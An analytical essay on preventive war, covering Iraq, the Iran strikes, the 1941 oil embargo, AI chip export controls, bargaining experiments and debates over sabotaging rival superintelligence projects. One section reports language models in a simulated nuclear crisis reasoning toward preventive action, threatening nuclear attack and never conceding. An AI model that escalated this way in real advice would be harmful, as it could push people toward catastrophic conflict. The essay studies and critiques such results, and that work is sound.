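A hegemon can also go to war over a programme that no longer exists. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, mainly on the grounds that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. About 4,500 American soldiers and well over 100,000 Iraqi civilians died in the war and the violence that followed.

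The United States invaded Iraq on a mistaken suspicion, like the hegemon in the model of hidden arming, but it could have checked that suspicion by letting IAEA inspectors continue their work. The inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002, and two weeks before the invasion the agency's head told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

The Iraq war may have influenced other states in opposite directions. Libya agreed to give up its secret nuclear programme in December 2003. North Korea, which had left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that January as the invasion approached, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. In 2011 Western air strikes helped Libyan rebels overthrow and kill Muammar Gaddafi, who had agreed to disarm. Governments deciding whether to give up their own weapons programmes can readily conclude from his fate that disarming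 is dangerous.

### The attacks on Iran

Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria, because it had spread its programme over many sites, might have hidden others, and had enough experts to rebuild without much foreign help. They thought an attack less likely than the press suggested, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. The two countries bombarded each other in 2024. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined the attack.

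This 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's known enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that inspectors had never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). A longer war began on 28 February 2026. President Trump's aims included making sure that Iran could never have a nuclear weapon (Sullivan, *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?*, 2026), but most assessments since then describe a delay rather than permanent prevention.

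*What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain* (Ben-Yishai, 2026), published in June 2026, put the delay at three to five years. Ephraim Asculai, a nuclear expert interviewed in November for *The threat from Isfahan* (Shimon Cohen, 2026), also thought the strikes had set Iran back considerably but left it able to rebuild. The greatest remaining worry is Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran's Nuclear Program. Here's Where That Stands* (Jakes, 2026) cites a UN estimate of about 440 kilograms, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few more weeks of processing. With that much material, Iran might need only a small hidden plant. The estimates of several years may therefore describe how long Iran would take to restore its whole nuclear industry, and a first bomb could come sooner.

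The attacks damaged Iran's nuclear programme, but they also left the attackers knowing much less about it. The 440-kilogram figure for Iran's uranium stockpile dates from 13 June 2025, the day Israel attacked, and the IAEA can no longer establish how much uranium is left or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors have had no access to the key sites since then. The agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan enrichment plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*.

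Iran's intentions are just as uncertain. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although it was enriching uranium far beyond the needs of its power plant. Squassoni writes in *Nuclear costs of the Iran War* (2026) that even this latent ability to build one reportedly drove the decision to attack. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not go ahead under threat of attack, but it restated its commitment to inspections, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Iran may be bargaining for security or hiding a race for the bomb. If its government was undecided before the war, it now has a stronger reason to want one.

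The war's effects have also spread well beyond Iran. In late August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported that Iran was still disrupting shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and that the war was draining American military stocks. Squassoni relays an Iranian claim that four strikes hit the Bushehr nuclear power station, the closest 75 metres from the plant. A direct hit on a working reactor or its cooling systems could contaminate a large area.

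An attacker can turn delay into prevention only by striking again whenever the target rebuilds. Suppose each campaign gains four years and has an 80 per cent chance of success. Five successful campaigns in a row would keep the target from getting the bomb for 20 years, but the chance of that is about 33 per cent. The odds worsen if the target learns to dig deeper. Al-Monitor's *Iran’s Pickaxe mountain tests limits of Trump’s military options* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has hurried to test munitions that may reach deeper than the bombs it dropped on Iran's two main enrichment sites.

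### The oil embargo on Japan

The best-known example of economic denial, the 1941 embargo on Japan, hastened a war. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and in July 1941 it moved troops into southern Indochina. President Roosevelt responded by freezing Japanese assets in the United States. His officials then refused to release money for oil, so the freeze became a complete embargo, which Britain and the Dutch joined. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and had reserves for about two years.

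Japanese leaders could now predict when their fleet would run out of fuel. They also expected their navy to fall from about 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941 to about 30 per cent by 1944, because the United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme. They could get oil by withdrawing from China, which the army would not accept, or by seizing the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. They chose the oilfields, and in December they attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor to keep it from interfering. Bargaining models predict this kind of attack when harsh suppression is about to reduce a challenger's power. Japan's leaders doubted that they could win a long war, but they expected their position to get worse if they waited.

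The conflict predated the embargo, which the United States imposed in response to Japanese conquests after milder restrictions on scrap metal and aviation fuel in 1940 had failed to stop them. If the United States had kept selling oil, it would have supplied Japan's war in China and perhaps further expansion. But the embargo left Japan to choose between a humiliating retreat and an early war, for which the United States was not yet ready. The war ended the Japanese challenge, but it killed more than 100,000 Americans and far more Japanese and other Asian people.

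### Cold War export controls

The controls that the United States and its allies placed on the Soviet bloc after 1949 worked more slowly and were less provocative. Through a committee called CoCom, they agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear equipment and advanced industrial goods not to sell to it. The controls lasted until 1994 and did not lead to war. They did not threaten the Soviet Union with sudden collapse, because it had its own oil, food and heavy industry and had never depended on Western technology as Japan depended on American oil.

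Export controls did not keep the Soviet Union from the most important weapons. It tested a hydrogen bomb in 1953 and launched the first satellite in 1957. Controls probably did more harm in computing, where Soviet engineers spent years copying American machines. But central planning and poor manufacturing also held Soviet computing back, and their effects are hard to separate from those of the controls.

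Enforcement depended on allies who wanted to trade. In 1957 Britain dropped the allies' extra restrictions on trade with China. In the early 1980s a Japanese and a Norwegian company secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. Denial can also create new competitors. In the 1960s the United States held up sales of powerful computers to France's nuclear programme. The French government responded with a plan to build up its own computer industry, and France still tested a hydrogen bomb in 1968.

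CoCom outlived the Soviet Union. In that sense, a long enough delay can prevent a rival from ever catching up, because the rival may collapse or change first. But CoCom's export controls were at most a small part of why the Soviet Union collapsed, and a dominant power cannot count on its rival collapsing.

### American controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States stopped companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. A few weeks earlier, President Biden's national security adviser had said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the country should keep "as large of a lead as possible". Although the government gave military reasons for the controls, the policy is suppression because it aims for the largest possible lead in a general-purpose technology.

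The rules have changed repeatedly. Nvidia, the leading American designer, first made weaker chips for China that fell just below the limits, and the government tightened the rules in 2023 to cover them. In January 2026, under President Trump, the Commerce Department loosened the rules by considering sales of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of refusing almost all of them. Sellers had to have the chips tested in the United States and could send China no more than half as many as they sold to American customers. The stricter policy still applied to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and much of the most advanced chip-making equipment.

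There is good evidence that China is short of computing power. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its chips use more energy for the same work. If capacity at such sites grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, a gap of this size would equal about three years of growth.

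The comparison covers two sites, not two countries, and a company can spread its work over several smaller data centres. Export controls also did not cause the whole gap, since Nvidia and its Taiwanese manufacturer were well ahead before 2022. But the shortage is in the area the controls target, and the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, complained in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

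DeepSeek also provides some of the best evidence that China is finding substitutes. In January 2025 it released a model that came close to the best American ones, which it had built using chips that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market. In December 2026 the company announced that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling a substantial share of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This shows that China can operate a popular AI service on its own chips, but not that Huawei can replace Nvidia for every purpose, because running a finished model is easier than training a new one.

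Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in 2025, saying they had pushed Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers. He had an obvious interest in selling to China, but the Chinese government's behaviour partly supports him. When the United States allowed sales of a weaker Nvidia chip that year, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it. But China had been subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so some of Huawei's progress would have happened without the controls. So far the controls seem to have delayed China, but nobody can measure well by how much, because that would require knowing how many chips China would have bought and made if trade had stayed open.

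China has retaliated economically rather than militarily, by restricting exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, metals that Western manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. In autumn 2025 the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export controls to many more Chinese companies, and China suspended its latest restrictions on rare earths in return. A hegemon that denies a rival one technology may itself depend on that rival for something else.

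The controls also differ from the oil embargo in ways that make war less likely. Japan was about to lose power it already had, whereas China keeps its existing chips and makes more every year. Japan could also hope to seize the oil it needed, but China would find it much harder to capture a working chip industry by invading Taiwan, because the factories there depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. The risk of war would grow if Chinese leaders came to believe that falling behind in AI would soon leave China unable to defend itself.

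## Laboratory bargaining games and simulated crises

Experimenters can test causes of conflict on a small scale by paying volunteers to play a bargaining game, changing one rule for some of them, and comparing how often each group fights. Historians can't run this kind of test on real wars, such as by replaying 1941 without the oil embargo to see whether Japan would still have attacked the United States.

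### Attacks when the future matters more

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley tested Fearon's model of preventive war on 72 students. Pairs of players divided a resource worth $1 in each period. One player, whose power was about to rise, proposed a division, and the other accepted it or fought. A fight cost each player 20 cents, and the winner took the whole resource in that period and every later one. The rising player had a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first period and a 70 per cent chance after that.

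After each period, a computer decided at random whether the game would continue. Half of the students played with a 70 per cent chance of another period and half with a 30 per cent chance. At 70 per cent, the declining player could expect about $2.13 from attacking at once and at most $1.56 from peace, so the model predicts an attack whatever the offer. At 30 per cent, attacking was worth only 80 cents, and an offer of 73 cents should have prevented an attack.

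Each student played everyone else in a group of 12, then played them all again. In the second run, declining players attacked in the first period in 63 per cent of the longer games and 51 per cent of the shorter ones. If the length of the game made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would appear about 8 per cent of the time. The evidence is stronger for generous offers. When the rising player offered at least 70 cents, the declining player attacked in 61 per cent of the longer games and 35 per cent of the shorter ones. Many of the other attacks in the shorter games followed offers that were too low.

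In the first run, the overall attack rates were almost the same, at 54 and 55 per cent. The students seem to have needed practice to see how much they would lose by becoming weaker, and a national leader, who may face a rising rival only once, may not get that practice.

### Changing the shift, the cost and the power to promise

In *Preventive Wars*, a 2022 University of Nottingham discussion paper, Abbink, Dong and Huang used a simpler game to test more of the bargaining models' conditions. They had 470 students in Nanjing each play 20 rounds. Each round had two stages, with 10 tokens to divide in each. The rising player proposed a division, and the declining player either accepted it or fought for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each side 5 tokens and cancelled any earlier payment. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage but only 30 per cent in the second.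 Five tokens were worth one yuan, and students in the main sessions earned about 64 yuan ($9.90) for an hour.

Only the declining player could attack. This rule removes any motive for preemptive war and leaves only the fear of worse terms later.

An attack in the first stage was worth 11 tokens on average (80 per cent of 20, minus the cost of 5). The rising player could offer at most 10 in that stage. It had no reason to pay more in the second stage, when fighting would be worth only 1 token to its opponent. The model therefore predicts an attack every time. The other versions of the game each changed one rule.

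| Version | Change from the basic game | Model predicts an attack? | Attacks in the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | Yes | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift | Declining player starts with a 70% chance of winning | No | 41.0% |
| Binding offers | Computer enforces the offer for the second stage | No | 44.3% |
| High cost | Fighting costs each side 9 tokens | No | 26.8% |
| Low cost | Fighting costs each side 1 token | Yes | 71.8% |
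| Conversation | Players can exchange messages for two minutes first | Yes | 28.9% |
| Repeated play | Same partner and same role in all 20 rounds | Yes | 37.4% |

The students attacked less often than the model predicts where it predicts certain war, and more often where it predicts peace. Caution explains part of the shortfall, because an attacker in the basic game had a one-in-five chance of losing 5 tokens and, more than half of the time, could have had 10 for certain by not attacking. Some players may also have accepted an offer of all 10 tokens in the first stage as fair, since it was half of the round's 20. Still, 47 per cent of declining players attacked after receiving that offer.

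The cost of fighting made a larger difference. At the low cost, an attack was worth 15 tokens, and 65 per cent of declining players attacked even when the other side offered all 10. At the high cost, an attack was worth 7 tokens, and 8 per cent attacked after the same offer. Attacks had almost disappeared by the later rounds at the high cost. This supports the bargaining models' claim that leaders are more likely to choose preventive war when they expect to lose little by fighting.

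Some of the unpredicted attacks followed poor offers. With the smaller shift, an offer of 9 tokens would have been enough to prevent an attack, but rising players offered 7.7 on average. Other attacks are harder to explain as calculated choices. In the basic game, declining players who had kept the peace in the first stage fought in the second 11 per cent of the time, although fighting then never left them better off on average. Nearly all of these fights came when the two offers together gave them less than half of the tokens. Punishing an unfair deal at one's own expense fits Lebow's wars of standing and revenge better than it fits the bargaining models.

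Binding offers removed the commitment problem, yet attacks fell only from 57 to 44 per cent. The rising player had to promise at least 11 tokens over the two stages to match the value of an attack, and in 42 per cent of cases it promised less. Even when the promise was sufficient, declining players still attacked 32 per cent of the time. Declining players earned 11.8 tokens a round with binding offers, compared with 10.2 in the basic game, while rising players earned no more than before. A challenger may therefore see little reason to bind itself, even if that would make war less likely.

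### Conversation and repeated play

Two minutes of conversation cut the attack rate by about half, although nothing the players said was binding. They often settled on an equal split, with the declining player receiving either 10 tokens at once and none later or 5 in each stage. The second arrangement requires the declining player to trust the rising player, who could keep everything in the second stage. When offered 5 tokens in the first stage, declining players attacked 31 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent in the basic game. Conversation was replaced in another version by a single number, the rising player's announcement of its later offer, and this had no measurable effect. The players were students at the same university, who may find it easier to agree on what is fair than a hegemon and its challenger, which often disagree about it.

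Attacks also became less common when the same two students played all 20 rounds. This seems to contradict Tingley's finding that a longer future makes attacks more likely, but the balance of power changed differently in the two games. In the Nanjing game, it reset every round, so a declining player who kept the peace would be strong again a few minutes later and could punish a stingy partner. In Tingley's game, the declining player stayed weak, which is closer to the position of a hegemon that lets a challenger overtake it.

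The challenger could not limit its own rise in either game, and the hegemon could slow it only by going to war. The experiments therefore do not test Chadefaux's argument that rivals can avoid war by bargaining over power itself.

### What citizens say they would do

In *Rising Power on the Mind*, Tingley turned from games for money to public opinion. In late 2013 and early 2014, he asked 1,372 Americans about an imaginary island that the United States shared with another country, which was growing stronger and wanted a small part of the American territory. Respondents were more likely to refuse and risk a conflict if they read that the other country would become much more powerful rather than slightly more powerful. This effect disappeared if they also read that both governments would publicly agree to the new division.

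Nobody would have enforced that agreement, so it makes no difference in the bargaining models. Many people may think a government should keep its word, and expect other governments to do so. But the respondents risked nothing by trusting the other country, whereas the students in Nanjing could lose tokens.

Another 1,388 Americans read a scenario about an island, in which the United States had already become stronger and could demand more land. Most did not want to demand more, though support for doing so was higher after a large rise in American power. This result supports the power transition theorists' idea of a satisfied challenger, but only weakly, because the respondents were judging their own country. Tingley cites research suggesting that people seldom see their own country's power as a threat to others. The citizens of a hegemon might therefore fear a challenger whose own citizens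 do not want to exploit their new strength.

### Language models as nuclear-armed leaders

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) replaced human players with the language models GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two models played the leaders of nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War superpowers. The study covered 21 games, six between each pair of models and one for each model against a copy of itself. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, forecast the other's move and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

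Some scenarios set a rising power against a declining hegemon. Payne compared the models' written reasoning in these games with the predictions of power transition theory. He reports that in 100 per cent of them the models reasoned about a closing window of opportunity and showed a motive to act before the balance shifted, and he quotes examples of both. These figures do not show how often a model reasoned this way within a game, which side did so, or whether the reasoning determined its action.

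The percentage also comes from six games at most. The power-transition games were among the nine without a deadline, and at least three of those nine were about an alliance instead. Even if only 60 per cent of power-transition games produced preventive reasoning, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of seeing it in all six.

The scenario's wording accounts for part of the result. Claude, playing the rising power in one game, cited the scenario's explicit warning that "this opportunity may not come again" and concluded that it had to press its advantage. Because this reasoning repeats the instructions, it is poor evidence that shifting power leads to preventive thinking. A rising power also has little reason for preventive action, since it can usually expect to do better by waiting. In the passages Payne quotes, the models playing declining hegemons mostly cited the risk of looking weak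 to other states, though Claude once gave the prospect of further decline as a reason to act.

The models had also probably learned the theory during training. Their training text contains a great deal of writing on strategy, very likely including Thucydides and the modern literature on rising powers. A model given the words "declining hegemon" may reproduce a familiar argument even if the game gives it no reason to.

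In response to the general worry about historical framing, Payne notes that the three models behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. Claude often threatened strategic nuclear attack, for example, while GPT-5.2 was much more restrained in games without a deadline. This shows that the framing did not dictate everything the models did. But preventive reasoning appeared in every power-transition game, so the framing could still have caused it, even though other behaviour varied. A better test would leave out the warning about the vanishing opportunity, use neutral labels for the two states, and compare these games with otherwise identical ones in which power stayed constant.

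No model chose any of the eight available concessions in any game. This is weaker evidence against accommodation than it appears, because the rules favoured escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action in a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Conceding brought no comparable reward, so the models had little reason to try it.

GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of the eight with a deadline, in which it escalated much further. Tingley's students, by contrast, attacked less when the future was short. GPT-5.2 may have acted differently because it faced certain defeat if it was behind when time ran out. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. Behaviour that depends this much on framing is a poor guide to how newer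 models would act, let alone how a superintelligent hegemon might reason. The models are also unreliable substitutes for human leaders. Payne cites a study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

### Why attack rates in games are not rates of war

The experiments with students give good evidence that a preventive motive can cause attacks on its own. The declining players had no reason to fear a surprise attack and knew the exact odds, yet many still paid to fight. More did so when the shift in power was larger or fighting cost less. Payne's simulation is much weaker evidence, since the prompt and the training text could have produced the same reasoning. It is more useful for learning how particular models respond to particular instructions.

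These results do not give a rate of war between states. The Nanjing students attacked in 27 per cent of rounds at the high cost and 72 per cent at the low one, and the experimenters chose both costs. The 57 per cent in the basic game supports neither MacDonald and Parent's figures for great powers nor Allison's 75 per cent, although it lies between them. To convert it into a rate for states, researchers would need to know how costly each war would have been and how far power was going to shift. The students could also only accept an offer or fight, while governments can look for allies, build more weapons or keep negotiating.

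Small stakes matter less for testing the mechanism, because the bargaining models depend on the relative size of the payoffs. Larger stakes could still change behaviour in either direction. The prospect of millions of deaths might restrain a leader, but fear for the country's survival might make the leader readier to attack. One way to check is to look for the same mechanism in a real decision, as Kai Quek (2015) did by combining laboratory experiments with a case study of Japan before the Pacific War. Unlike Tingley's players, who were shown their chances on a screen, Japan's leaders had to estimate theirs against the United States.

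## Whether rivals would attack before one side gains superintelligence

The United States is the world's strongest country and leads in AI. If it came close to building superintelligence, it would be both the dominant power and the rising one, so its rivals, rather than the United States, would have the motive to attack preventively. China, for example, might attack to stop the United States from gaining a permanent lead. Copeland's theory allows for this, since he expects that when there are only two great powers, a declining state may attack even if it is the weaker one.

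### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival project that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a model's training to physical damage to the computers the project needs. If every government knows this, none should make such a bid. They call this deterrent Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still retaliate and destroy it.

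They argue that a rival has reason to act whether the project goes well or badly. If the leading state loses control of its superintelligence, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to dominate everyone else. A promise to use the system peacefully would not help much, because of the commitment problem. Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break any earlier agreement and nobody could punish it.

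The threat is aimed in particular at AI research and development that runs without people. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja call this an intelligence recursion in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, their AI Frontiers reply to critics. They think it is the most plausible way for a small lead to become dominance. Suppose a rival is six months behind and the leader's capability, on an invented scale, triples every year. The leader is then about 1.7 times as capable as its rival. If automated research raised the growth to a thousandfold a year, the same six months would make the leader about 32 times as capable.

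For the threat to deter anyone, rivals must be able to see a dangerous project in time and disrupt it, and they must believe that losing the race would be ruinous. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the technical requirement more strictly. Outsiders must be able to detect and interrupt some level of progress, and doing so must prevent anyone from developing smarter-than-human systems.

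### Whether rivals could see and stop the project

Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is unmistakable. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI progress has no such signal, because a leader could add computing power and train larger models in many small steps, none of which would seem worth a war. A supporter of MAIM replied in the comments that thousands of AIs doing fully automated research would be a recognisable line, that this stage would probably last for months, and that governments could discuss such lines in advance. The line need not be exact. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet the uncertainty probably still makes Russia more careful.

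Governments can estimate the size of a data centre from satellite images, but they would find it much harder to tell what its computers are doing. To find out, they would need spies inside the leading companies, especially if those companies stopped releasing their best models. As in the model of hidden arming, a government that could not tell what a rival was doing might attack on suspicion.

Disruption may also fail, because a state can rebuild a data centre or spread its work over several sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr doubts that the United States or China could hit the hundreds of relevant targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sceptical, because advanced computing is still concentrated in fairly few places. Attacks on nuclear programmes have usually delayed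 them, and a delay might matter more in the development of superintelligence. A state six months behind could catch up if it interrupted the leader's work for six months and the leader did not do the same in return.

The attacker would also have to accept the risk of escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Mazarr adds that mutual assured destruction kept the peace during the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to do so. A leader that expected an attack would have reason to hide its project or speed it up.

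Delaney has put numbers on the argument by splitting it into three premises, each of which assumes that the ones above it hold.

| Premise | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China's government would fall or China would cease to be a great power | 70% |
| China acts, and delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | 60% |

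Multiplied together, these estimates give a probability of about 25 per cent that MAIM works as its supporters predict. They are one researcher's judgements. If each were 15 percentage points lower, the result would be 11 per cent, and if each were 15 points higher, it would be 48 per cent. The estimates also imply a probability of about 17 per cent that China does serious damage and the United States refuses to back down. That outcome accounts for most of the danger of a large war.

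### Whether a decisive strategic advantage is attainable

A rival that could still defend itself after losing the race would have much less reason to start a war over it. Whether nuclear powers could do so depends largely on whether AI could disable their weapons. According to LawAI, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligent systems could find an enemy's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with vast numbers of tiny drones. LawAI's commentators think he could be right but are unsure.

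James Fearon, whose work on bargaining and war underlies the models of preventive war, thinks that view is probably wrong. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even a state with superintelligence would struggle to escape nuclear retaliation. It would need either to destroy almost all of its enemy's weapons in a first strike or to have a nearly perfect defence against those that survived.

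A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. If the enemy had 200 such targets and the attacker had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only about 13 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would still be 82 per cent. The attacker also could not rehearse the operation, so Fearon doubts that any AI could reliably estimate the chance of success. He cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining data from the many sensors involved may be too hard for any computer, and that the defender can make it harder with decoys.

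Fearon considers a perfect defence even less likely, because the other side can add decoys, use missiles that change course or deliver its warheads another way. Russia has developed a nuclear-armed torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Nuclear weapons also weaken the link between wealth and military power. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk, so the side that cares more may prevail. If he is right, even explosive economic growth would not allow a country to conquer a nuclear-armed rival.

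Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, also questions how much advanced AI could achieve in ordinary warfare. Enemies adapt to new weapons, as both sides in Ukraine have done by using jamming and netting against drones. They also learn to be unpredictable, which limits what even a perfect strategist can achieve. Battlefield success does not guarantee control either. The United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted.

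These arguments are strongest when applied to an early superintelligence that has to work through factories, armies and known physics. Fearon accepts that an AI able to control people's minds on a large scale would defeat deterrence, but he considers such an AI fanciful. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) objects that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Delaney puts the chance that a lone superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage at more than 50 per cent. A commenter on his essay who had also studied the question put it below 10 per cent, and no experiment or historical case can settle such a disagreement.

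Fearon's argument also applies only to states with nuclear weapons, and only to their survival. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a superintelligent hegemon might dominate them while leaving the nuclear powers alone. China could then keep its government and territory but lose nearly all of its influence abroad. It would survive but no longer be a great power, which is disempowerment under Delaney's first premise.

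### Why the fear of an advantage could still matter

Governments act on what they expect, so a rival might attack to prevent an advantage that the leader could never have gained. The more likely the rival thinks that advantage is, the greater the risk of nuclear war at which sabotage still seems worthwhile. Suppose the rival values its present position at 1 and its position under the leader's domination at 0.2. Sabotage has a 50 per cent chance of removing the danger, but may also lead to a nuclear war that leaves the rival with nothing. If the rival thinks the leader has a 50 per cent chance of gaining a decisive advantage, sabotage is worthwhile on average as long as the risk of nuclear war is below 25 per cent. If it thinks the leader's chance is 10 per cent, that risk must be below about 4 per cent. The two estimates of the leader's chance roughly match those of Delaney and his commenter,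 and the other assumed numbers are invented.

In the same Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, is more worried than Fearon. He argues that the superpowers took years to develop the doctrines, talks and safeguards that made the Cold War fairly stable, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. A government that believed a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike at once, even with poor information. Brundage calls this preemptive war, though it is preventive in Levy's sense.

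Fearon does not rule out such a war. He thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike in calm conditions merely because AI has improved the chances of success. He sees greater danger in a crisis, when each side fears the other is about to strike. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so two governments could disagree about which was stronger and both go to war expecting to win.

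### How likely an attack is

In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios for preventive war over artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own AGI monopoly than to prevent a rival's.

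This second finding bears on how a superintelligent hegemon might behave. A state with the only AGI might be able to attack at less risk to itself, and it would know from experience what the technology could do. The danger of preventive war might therefore grow after one side wins the race to AGI. The United States, which showed restraint during its nuclear monopoly, is a partial counterexample.

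*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a retitled version of the paper quoted in the newsletter Import AI, sets out the framework behind these conclusions. It has four variables: what kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring the attacker, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. An attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first state with AGI to keep its lead. The framework is a way to organise judgements and does not give a measured rate of war.

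The low estimate conflicts less with Delaney's than it seems to. His second premise can be true even if rivals use only cyberattacks and covert sabotage, which governments already carry out against one another without going to war. He thinks China would probably start with these and be much less likely to take more violent measures.

Rendall and colleagues also see reasons to doubt that states would fight. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. A cyberattack might not stop a determined rival, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power's data centres over activity that looks harmless. Disbelief in superintelligence protects people from preventive war, but it also makes governments more likely to ignore the danger of losing control of their own AI.

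They still think a government might accept some risk of nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The comparison is imperfect because the Soviet missiles were recognisable weapons that American aircraft had photographed. A data centre that also runs commercial services would be a much less obvious target, and a government might struggle to convince its own public and allies to support an attack.

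The AI race could also cause a war indirectly, through Taiwan. The island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims it as its own territory. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make a crisis there more likely to end in war. Capturing the factories in working order would be very difficult, but a government that only wanted to deprive its rival of chips would not need them to work. Delaney notes that an attack on data centres would seem much less extraordinary if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

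### Restraint and resilience as an alternative

Mazarr would rather have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects. His plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small advances, at different times in different fields, and that turning it into new weapons and products will take years. If so, neither side would face a single moment when it had to act or be defeated.

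Besides making the promise, each side would gather good intelligence on the other's progress and keep investing enough in AI not to fall far behind. Above all, it would protect its computing and infrastructure so that no sudden attack could succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience, which it presents as neither a plan to win the race nor a way to slow it down.

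Mazarr's advice to disperse and defend computers conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to stay visible and vulnerable so that each side can stop the other. Good defences should calm both sides if progress is gradual, but if it is fast, a leader that protects its data centres may appear to be preparing a bid for dominance that nobody could stop. Continued investment has a similar drawback, because a rival may not be able to tell whether it is meant to keep up or to win. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to reassure them.

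Some cooperation might be possible without much trust. RAND researchers have modelled a race in which each side decides whether to speed up by weighing the benefit of being first against the risks it perceives. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended his own models of the race to include dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse or loss of control, and found that these could create conditions for cooperation.

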